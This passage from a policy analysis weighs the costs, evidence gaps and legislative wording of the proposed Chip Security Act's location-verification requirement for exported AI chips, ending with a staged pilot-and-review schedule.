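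The seller may cause more of this harm than the government does. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current rules, Nvidia and server makers are liable for what a reseller does with the chips only if they know it intends to divert them. A "red flag" obliges them to ask questions, and they can't avoid that duty by refusing to look. A missed location check could well count as a red flag. If a seller has other buyers waiting, its safest response is to drop the customer, even when a firewall caused the missed check.

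Heavier penalties would make sellers more cautious. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that penalties could start at four times the value of the unlawful transaction. For 2,000 chips, that would be at least $288 million. This might deter smuggling much better than today's fines, but it would also give sellers a strong reason to drop small foreign customers at the first missed check.

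Supporters can fairly reply that honest customers already risk being wrongly refused. An exporter with only a suspicious address and a vague business description may turn away a legitimate buyer that could have cleared itself with a quick reply. Whether tracking would increase or reduce wrongful refusals is unknown. A pilot could measure this by recording every delayed or cancelled order, who stopped it and whether the suspicion was correct.

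### Misplaced confidence in the checks

Inspectors can become so good at verifying declared activities that they neglect to look for hidden ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's experience in Iraq, where relying heavily on routine inspections of nuclear facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began using a much wider range of information about each state.

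Chip tracking has a similar weakness. Quick replies give BIS information only about the chips that replied. They don't cover chips on the way to their first installation, or show whether a Chinese company is legally renting the computing power. A busy official who sees the replies could still treat the customer as safe.

A tracking system would also compete with enforcement officers for money. Peters told the same hearing that BIS had about $191 million in funding in fiscal year 2025, and one member of Congress said it had only 11 export control officers checking goods overseas. The Trump administration has since asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. If Congress gave BIS a tracking system instead of more officers, BIS could have more flags but too few officers to investigate them.

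The Iraqi case shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how likely it is here. Tracking could have the opposite effect if quick replies saved inspectors from visiting compliant data centres. The CSET researchers think location verification would help enforcement, but say its shortcomings have received too little attention. Congress could guard against false confidence fairly cheaply by requiring some surprise inspections at sites that pass every check, and by publishing how often those inspections find missing chips.

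### Committing to the wrong design

Engineers are still changing their minds about how location verification should work. Tee and Happel, for example, proposed hardware fingerprints to replace the secret key that most delay-based designs depend on. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. The article concludes that no single approach works best everywhere, because customers and countries need different levels of precision and can bear different costs.

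A detailed mandate could therefore make chipmakers spend years maintaining an inferior method. It could also favour one company. If the rule were based on the way Nvidia's chips prove their identity, or relied on servers Nvidia ran, its rivals would have to imitate or depend on a competitor's system. And once thousands of data centres have installed a program and auditors have learned to use it, officials will be reluctant to admit it was a poor choice.

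The House committee's version of the bill reduces this danger by accepting several kinds of mechanism, and CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS considers prescribing one. But a company may then choose the weakest method that qualifies. CSET would limit the choice to methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In its judgement, only physical inspections and delay-based checks currently meet all four criteria, which leaves companies much less choice than the bill seems to offer.

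### Foreign customers and China's questions to Nvidia

Foreign buyers may dislike a chip that reports to a server the American government has approved, even if the chip sends only a signed number. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing overseas customers' trust, and CSIS asks whether such features would preserve trust in American technology or erode it.

The clearest example of an official reaction came from China, where the cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. No tracking law had passed at the time, so a proposal alone was enough to cause the dispute.

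Sales of the H20 did collapse, but several events could explain the fall. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the month Washington imposed a licence requirement that stopped further shipments. Washington relented in July, two weeks before the regulator's summons. From August to October, Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million. Its finance chief blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

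Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. According to Tom's Hardware, it generally restricts American AI chips to help domestic producers, led by Huawei, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports (cited in Crawford, *Where Are the Chips Now?*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that allowing H200 sales doesn't appear to have changed China's drive to make its own chips.

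The fall in sales had so many causes that nobody can say how much of it came from suspicion about tracking. The share could be close to zero if Beijing used the security question to justify a policy it already wanted. China is also a poor guide to other markets. A mandate would mostly affect data centres in countries such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, whose governments aren't trying to drive Nvidia out.

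Those customers may already be subject to tracking, even without a mandate. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location devices in some high-risk shipments of AI chips. A disclosed check with published limits might well bother an honest buyer less than a hidden device, but it might also add to the buyer's suspicions.

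Forecasts of business lost to distrust have a mixed record. After Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programs in 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The companies kept growing quickly, though nobody knows how much faster they would have grown without the revelations.

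Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement offers a better test. Officials could compare later orders from the foreign cloud companies it covers with those from foreign customers that don't have to run the software. They should exclude countries covered by the Commerce Department's November licensing rule, because it took effect 11 days before Nvidia's announcement and would reduce orders there anyway. The comparison would take several quarters and wouldn't capture the effect on buyers who object only to a *government* requirement, but it would provide the first real evidence on a question that both sides have mostly argued from intuition.

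### What waiting costs

Smuggling continues while officials test the mechanisms. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or nearly 19,000 a month. If that rate continued and a mechanism could stop 30% of the trade, each month of delay would let through about 5,600 chips that it could have stopped. Both assumptions are uncertain, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that no one can know how much smuggling location checks would deter.

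Delaying a smuggled chip shipment is not the same as stopping it permanently. Some smugglers would find another route once the mechanism was in place, so part of its benefit would fade even if deployment weren't delayed. However, chips smuggled during a pilot keep working for years, so a long pilot does much more harm than a short one.

Each month of delay, exporters also ship chips without the feature to honest customers. Even if Nvidia offers a software update later, the government loses its best source of leverage over a buyer once the sale is complete. If a million such chips were already abroad and exports added 500,000 a year, a two-year wait would double the total to two million. Officials would then have to persuade the owners to update those chips or leave them uncovered.

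Announcing a future requirement may lead some buyers to purchase chips earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025, probably to get ahead of tighter controls in April. A long pilot with a published end date would give smugglers plenty of notice. BIS could reduce the damage at little cost by having sellers record each chip's certificate and buyer now, so that a later rule could cover chips sold during the pilot.

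Without a working location check, officials may refuse exports to an honest foreign buyer because they can't be confident the chips will stay where they are sent. A check could make some of those sales possible. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS made one kind of bulk authorisation depend on the buyer's ability to verify that chips hadn't left the country, and named delay-based checks as a possible method. The Trump administration abandoned the wider set of rules in May 2025, so nobody learned how many extra sales the condition would have allowed.

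The question matters more now that BIS requires licences for more destinations. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. He expects the November rule to affect hundreds of billions of dollars of capital flows. If better assurance allowed even $1 billion of additional legitimate sales, those sales would be worth about 30 times the direct annual cost calculated above, though only part of the revenue would be profit.

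CBO, however, expects the bill to increase refusals. Both effects are possible, because BIS could approve buyers who prove where their chips are and reject those who can't. Licensing officers could start recording now, for each refusal, whether a reliable location check would have changed the decision. Without this record, neither chipmakers nor the bill's supporters can show which effect is larger.

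Six companies that sell tracking technology also joined the debate, signing a letter in June 2026. GeoComply, which supports the Act, already advertises chip-smuggling detection to exporters in *Location verification for export controls* and invites them to book a demonstration. The vendors' interest suggests that governments could invite competing bids instead of relying on Nvidia. But vendors profit from an early mandate whether or not it catches smugglers, so their views on the danger of waiting need independent support.

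### How firm the figures are

In the table below, "measured" means that someone has counted the quantity, and "estimated" means that analysts derived it from stated data or assumptions. "Conjectured" means that the cost is plausible, but its size is little better than a guess.

| Cost | Who bears it | Best available figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware for location checks | Chipmakers | Under $1 million | Estimated |
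| Landmark servers | Chipmakers or another operator | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Estimated |
| Extra BIS staff | US taxpayers | $12 million over 2026–2031 | Estimated |
| Visits to flagged sites | BIS or exporters | $4 million a year in the example | Conjectured |
| Customers' staff time | Data centre owners | $12.5 million a year in the example | Conjectured |
| Additional licence refusals | Exporters and buyers | CBO expects more, but gives no number | Conjectured |
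| New security weaknesses | Data centre owners | None | Conjectured |
| Deliveries delayed by false alarms | Honest buyers | $1.2 million to $1.6 million per 2,000 chips per month | Conjectured |
| Weaker enforcement elsewhere | The public | None | Conjectured |
| Lock-in to a poor design | Chipmakers and customers | None | Conjectured |
| Fall in H20 sales in China | Nvidia | From $4.6 billion to about $50 million a quarter | Measured, but the share due to tracking fears is unknown |
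| Lost trust in other countries | US chipmakers | None | Conjectured |
| Chips diverted during a delay | The public | About 5,600 a month, if checks would stop 30% | Conjectured, from an estimate of past smuggling |
| Chips sold without the feature | Future enforcers | 500,000 a year in the example | Conjectured, though chipmakers could count them |
| Legitimate exports refused for lack of assurance | Exporters and buyers | None | Conjectured |

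## Writing a requirement that follows the evidence

Most of the harms on both sides are still conjecture, so any rule Commerce writes in 2027 will rest partly on guesses. That is less dangerous if the law requires officials to test those guesses and lets them change the rule afterwards. Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have moved toward this, although the fullest recent version still wouldn't require a field trial.

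### How the wording changed

The clause that creates the duty has become steadily looser. The bill of May 2025, in the copy on congress.wiki, would have required every covered chip to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification". The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which is looser because an auditor can help secure a chip without fitting anything to it. An August amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required only that the mechanism permit location verification.

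| Version | Deadline | What the mechanism must do | Limit on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Implement location verification | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment |
| July 2025 | One year | Implement location verification, though audits count | Same |
| August 2025 | One year | Permit location verification | Same |
| March 2026 | One year | Reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | Same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
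| 28 June 2026 | One year | Same as March 2026 | Same feasibility test, and only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |

All five versions kept the phrase "feasible and appropriate". A technique can be feasible without anyone having measured how well it works, so the H100 prototypes might satisfy that test.

The June version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs most from the others because an assessment comes first and the requirement must be consistent with its recommendations. Under the March wording, which Rehman quotes, Commerce would have had to push verification as far as practicable even if its own study had found a lighter approach better.

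Nobody outside the negotiations knows which wording Congress will vote on. Eastland doesn't identify the negotiators' starting version, and because the Act entered through the Senate's defence bill, the House's June wording may not have survived. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said on 3 December that the text would have to come out that weekend to meet a funding deadline on 11 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Members may therefore have less than a week to read it. They should check first whether an assessment still precedes the rule, whether the rule has to follow its findings, whether audits still count, and whether Commerce can vary the requirement by country.

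### What Commerce would have to show

Under the June text, the assessment would start on the day the Act became law. Within 210 days, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms that effectively detect diversion and are technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technology leadership. It would have to publish a proposed rule within 270 days and a final one within a year. These duties do not address large parts of the five claims that a mandate depends on.

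| Claim | What the June text would require | When | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion is large enough to matter | Nothing directly | – | An estimate of how many chips smugglers divert |
| The mechanism works in ordinary use | A judgement that it is technically feasible | 210 days | A field trial with error rates |
| It works against smugglers | A judgement that it effectively detects diversion | 210 days | An attack test before the first rule |
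| It adds to enforcement | Nothing directly, though Commerce may make companies report failed checks | One year | A comparison with inspections |
| Benefits exceed costs | An analysis of costs and a judgement of cost-effectiveness | 210 days | A value for each chip kept out of China |

The bill requires Commerce to estimate what it would cost to defeat anti-tampering methods "at-scale". That is a good question to ask about smugglers, and it is close to the cost per chip that a red team should measure. But the estimate belongs to a later assessment, due two years after enactment, which is a year too late for the first rule. Moving the question into the first assessment, and extending it to location checks, would probably improve the bill more than any other single change. Commerce could also do this voluntarily.

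Commerce would be judging its own work, because nobody outside the department has to test anything or approve the conclusions. It only has to consult three other departments, the public and a long list of experts. The June text also extends the 2018 export control law's exemption from most court review to the new rules. It does at least require Commerce to publish a draft, which the 2018 law doesn't.

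**Accepted mechanisms.** Audits, company certifications and delay-based checks all qualify under the definition. Certification is stricter than it sounds, because only a company based in the United States, its subsidiary or an entity that Commerce considers reliable can certify. An American company must also show continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A new shell company in Malaysia couldn't certify its own chips. Audits are weaker, because the June text kept the "periodic" visits that Rehman criticised.

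Any other mechanism has to demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Random return requests could qualify. The same standard should probably apply to the three named mechanisms, and "significant confidence" should probably be defined with a number. Otherwise a new method would face a clearer test than an audit would, even if the audit were badly run.

The June text would let Commerce set different requirements by region and by company, according to the risk of diversion. This is one of its best features, since a timed reply works much better in Singapore than in Hanoi. Commerce must also explain how the rule would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

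Two clauses that look like bans state only, if read literally, that the Act doesn't *direct* Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The clause on physical changes mentions only location verification, so Commerce could perhaps still require a tamper-evident enclosure in a later round. An outright prohibition would better reassure a foreign customer who worries about kill switches.

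### If the findings are negative

Governments need less evidence at the start for a mandate that officials can easily undo. The June version is much easier to undo than the May 2025 bill, which would have bound Commerce to location verification whatever it learned. Under the June version, if the assessment found that delay-based checks are too easy to fool, Commerce could recommend audits, and the final rule would require them.

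A more sweeping negative finding has no clear outlet. If Commerce concluded that smuggling had become too small to justify any new requirement, it would still have to recommend a set of mechanisms and impose them. The waiver wouldn't help much. To use it, the Commerce secretary must find all of the following:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness
- they are inconsistent with national security interests
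- existing export control powers haven't dealt with the problems caused by a large supply of foreign chips outside the Act's requirements

The secretary must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. These conditions cover a case in which Huawei is winning customers in Malaysia because its chips carry no location check, but not one in which the mechanism fails.

Evidence for such a waiver would have to come from the relevant market. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. American controls and Beijing's own policy already limit Nvidia there, so Huawei's sales are weak evidence of how a Malaysian or Emirati buyer would react to tracking.

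The later reviews are mostly about tightening the requirements. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three more years, Commerce would look for "enhancements" to the mechanisms. It could require an enhancement up to two years after finishing the assessment that identified it, so a binding rule on tamper protection might not come until four years after enactment. Commerce may recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms, but it doesn't have to consider in any review whether the mechanisms are worth keeping. One added sentence could fix that by requiring Commerce to include in each report how many diverted chips the requirement had found and at what cost.

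### Whether a pilot fits into the year

A one-year pilot of the kind described earlier would run location checks from the fifth month through the tenth. Under the June deadlines, the report and the proposed rule would both be due before those checks ended. If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, when the checks had run for less than three months, and the proposed rule on 27 September. The full results would arrive just as Commerce had to issue the final rule.

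Commerce could still use a pilot by writing conditional recommendations. In its July report, it could recommend signals for every country where the pilot meets its pass marks by the end of October, and surprise inspections everywhere else. The proposed rule could set out both options, and the final rule would apply the results. This is legitimate as long as officials publish the pass marks before they see the data. This schedule leaves only about two months to analyse the results and finish the rule, so any delay would force a decision on partial evidence.

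Congress could relieve the pressure by setting two deadlines. After a year, exporters would have to account for their chips by any accepted method, and Commerce would have another six months to decide on signals. Audits and records would provide some oversight in the meantime, so the delay would do less harm than six months without any requirement.

The June text provides no money for a trial. If the final package authorises a trial, it may have to end within two years. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the House adopted an amendment that would set this limit for any pilot program in the defence bill. Two years is enough for this pilot, but the amendment would not limit a mandate that follows it.

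### The container-scanning deadline

In August 2007, Congress required that by July 2012 every shipping container bound for the United States go through a radiation detector and an imaging machine at a foreign port. It set that deadline before it had any results from the three-port trial it had ordered the year before, which didn't begin full operations until October 2007.

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the program in 2009. Three low-volume ports had scanned between 54% and 86% of their US-bound containers on average, but they handled less than 3% of container shipments to the United States. Officials at two larger ports, Hong Kong and Busan, hadn't sustained a rate above 5%, partly because many containers at big ports move from ship to ship without passing through a gate where a scanner could check them. Two years after full scanning had become law, the auditors recommended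 studying whether it was feasible and worth its cost.

The law let the Secretary of Homeland Security extend the deadline by two years at a time if at least two conditions from a list were met. The conditions were sensible and included serious disruption to trade and scanners with too many false alarms. But the law set no numerical thresholds for them and didn't limit the number of extensions. Janet Napolitano, then the secretary, used the clause in 2012, and her successor, Jeh Johnson, used it again in 2014 and 2016. Almost nobody complied with the scanning requirement, but it stayed in law, and Congress never had to choose between repealing it and paying for full scanning.

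The chip case is easier in several ways. Scanning containers at a port takes land, machines, staff and a foreign government's agreement, while a timed reply uses software and an existing network connection. A few American companies design most of the chips, so Commerce has leverage that it never had over hundreds of foreign ports. The June text also allows alternatives, while the 2007 law specified the equipment and required 100% coverage. Chips are harder in one respect, because the owner of a smuggled chip can unplug it to avoid the check.

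The port figures still show why the choice of trial sites matters. A pilot that covered only Singapore's best data centres could produce a result like the 86% figure, and officials would discover results like Hong Kong's only after the rule took effect. An extension clause for chips should also have a limit. After one extension, for instance, the requirement could switch automatically to audits unless Congress voted to keep it.

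### Choices that keep the rule adjustable

Commerce can already attach conditions to export licences, so it could start by requiring location checks in the riskiest countries without waiting for a general rule. Its November rule on overseas data centres is a rough model. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before hearing comments and revise afterwards. Conditions on individual licences are also easier to correct than a worldwide regulation, and the sites they cover would be available for a pilot.

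The weakness of these conditions is that officials can negotiate them in private. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports on a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, about H200 sales to China. According to the summary, Commerce shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance. The Chinese companies suggested edits, and Teter explained their position to US agencies on a call. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any edits, and the department says it has long discussed conditions with applicants. Customers can reasonably comment on whether a location check would disrupt their work, but they shouldn't help set the error rate at which they fail it. Commerce should therefore publish one standard set of conditions for location checks.

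A rule can set a performance standard, such as finding 80% of test diversions within 30 days, instead of naming a technology. Companies could then switch to a better method without a new rule. The figures need care because a time limit can in effect determine which technology companies use. If an auditor visits every *T* days and always notices a missing chip, and smugglers move chips at random times, the chance of finding a diversion within 30 days is 30/*T*. Quarterly audits would find about a third in time, and yearly audits only 8%. To reach 80%, the auditor would have to visit every 37 days. With a limit of 180 days, two visits a year would find nearly all diversions in time.

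Officials should therefore base the limit on what investigators need. If investigators want to stop a second shipment to the same buyer, 30 days may be right. If they mainly want evidence for a prosecution, six months could be enough, and audits would be a serious alternative to signals.

The June text directs Commerce to develop incentives for adopting the mechanisms. Faster licences would be the obvious one, because they would give honest buyers with large chip orders a strong reason to join. Smugglers would mostly stay out, so inspectors could concentrate on buyers who hadn't joined. But if replies were easy to fake, smugglers would get faster licences too. Commerce should therefore offer faster licences only after a red team has measured how hard it is to fake a reply.

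**Automatic expiry.** An expiry date would force officials to defend the requirement with evidence or lose it. In 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, a former congressman who voted for the measure recalls in Townhall. Because Congress had fixed the classification in law, the executive branch couldn't reverse it until Congress gave back the authority in early 2013. This example better supports including a way to undo such a law than the former congressman's conclusion that the chip bills should stay out of the defence package altogether, especially since a location check is a much lighter burden than treating a product as a weapon.

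An expiry date has its own risks. Chipmakers might do the minimum until it passes, and Congress can fail to renew the requirement for unrelated reasons. The main US export control law lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the period until 2018. It would be safer to let only the signal requirement expire and keep the records and audits in place.

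A **trigger** changes the rule when a measurement passes a set threshold, without new rule-making. Triggers are most useful for security flaws, because a newly published attack could make every chip's reply worthless within days. But they work only if someone reliable does the measuring, and companies will dispute any figure that costs them money. NIST could keep the figures, and GAO could audit them.

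The threshold for withdrawing a requirement should be looser than the one for imposing it. If both were set at a false alarm rate of 0.2% and a country's true rate were exactly that, its measured rate would exceed the threshold by chance in about half of all quarters, and the rule would keep switching on and off. Commerce could instead require signals once the measured rate is 0.2% or lower, and withdraw the requirement only after two consecutive quarters above 0.5%.

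### A staged schedule

The schedule below assumes that the president signs the June version on 31 December 2026. Commerce could follow the schedule without further legislation, because it would have to account for chips throughout but could change the method. The thresholds are examples.

| Date | Step | Evidence needed to go further | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2027 | Exporters record each new chip's certificate and buyer. Commerce publishes its pass marks and inspects 3,000 randomly chosen chips. | More than 0.1% of chips diverted | Keep records and audits, and drop signals |
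| May–October 2027 | Pilot under licence conditions, with a conditional report in July and a proposed rule in September | All the pilot's pass marks, country by country | Use surprise inspections and random returns in the countries that fail |
| 31 December 2027 | Final rule, with signals only in countries that passed | A full year of results | Withdraw signals after two bad quarters |
| During 2028 | Add more countries | The same marks at local sites | Stay with inspections there |
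| 31 December 2028 | First review of tamper protection | Copying a key costs under $20,000 a chip, and an enclosure has passed attack tests and a year of ordinary use | Keep the software and look again a year later |
| 31 December 2031 | Signal requirement expires | Signals still find more diverted chips than inspections for the same money | Return to records and audits |

The 0.1% threshold comes from the earlier cost estimate of about $31 million a year. If smugglers had diverted 0.1% of a million chips, or 1,000 chips, a system that found 80% of them in a year would cost about $39,000 per chip found, roughly the price of a chip. Officials who value keeping a chip from a Chinese military laboratory at more than that should choose a lower threshold. If all 3,000 sampled chips were located, officials could be 95% confident that the diverted share was below about 0.1%, provided that the missing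 chips weren't concentrated among a few buyers.

Suppose Malaysia meets every target in the pilot, but slow networks in Vietnam leave 3% of compliant chips flagged even after reminders and calls. The final rule would require signals in Malaysia and surprise inspections in Vietnam. Then, in March 2029, researchers publish a way to copy a chip's key for $500. Because that is below the rule's $20,000 trigger, a quick reply from Malaysia would immediately stop being enough to clear a chip. Inspectors would visit a random sample of the sites that had been passing, and chipmakers would have six months to repair the flaw.

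If a firmware update raised the cost above $20,000, Commerce could rely on the replies again. If the flaw exposed the key fused into the chip, no update could repair it, so Malaysia would move to inspections and Commerce would have a specific reason to consider requiring new hardware. Either way, the inspectors would have to be trained and in place before the attack appeared, so BIS couldn't stop hiring them just because the signals were working.
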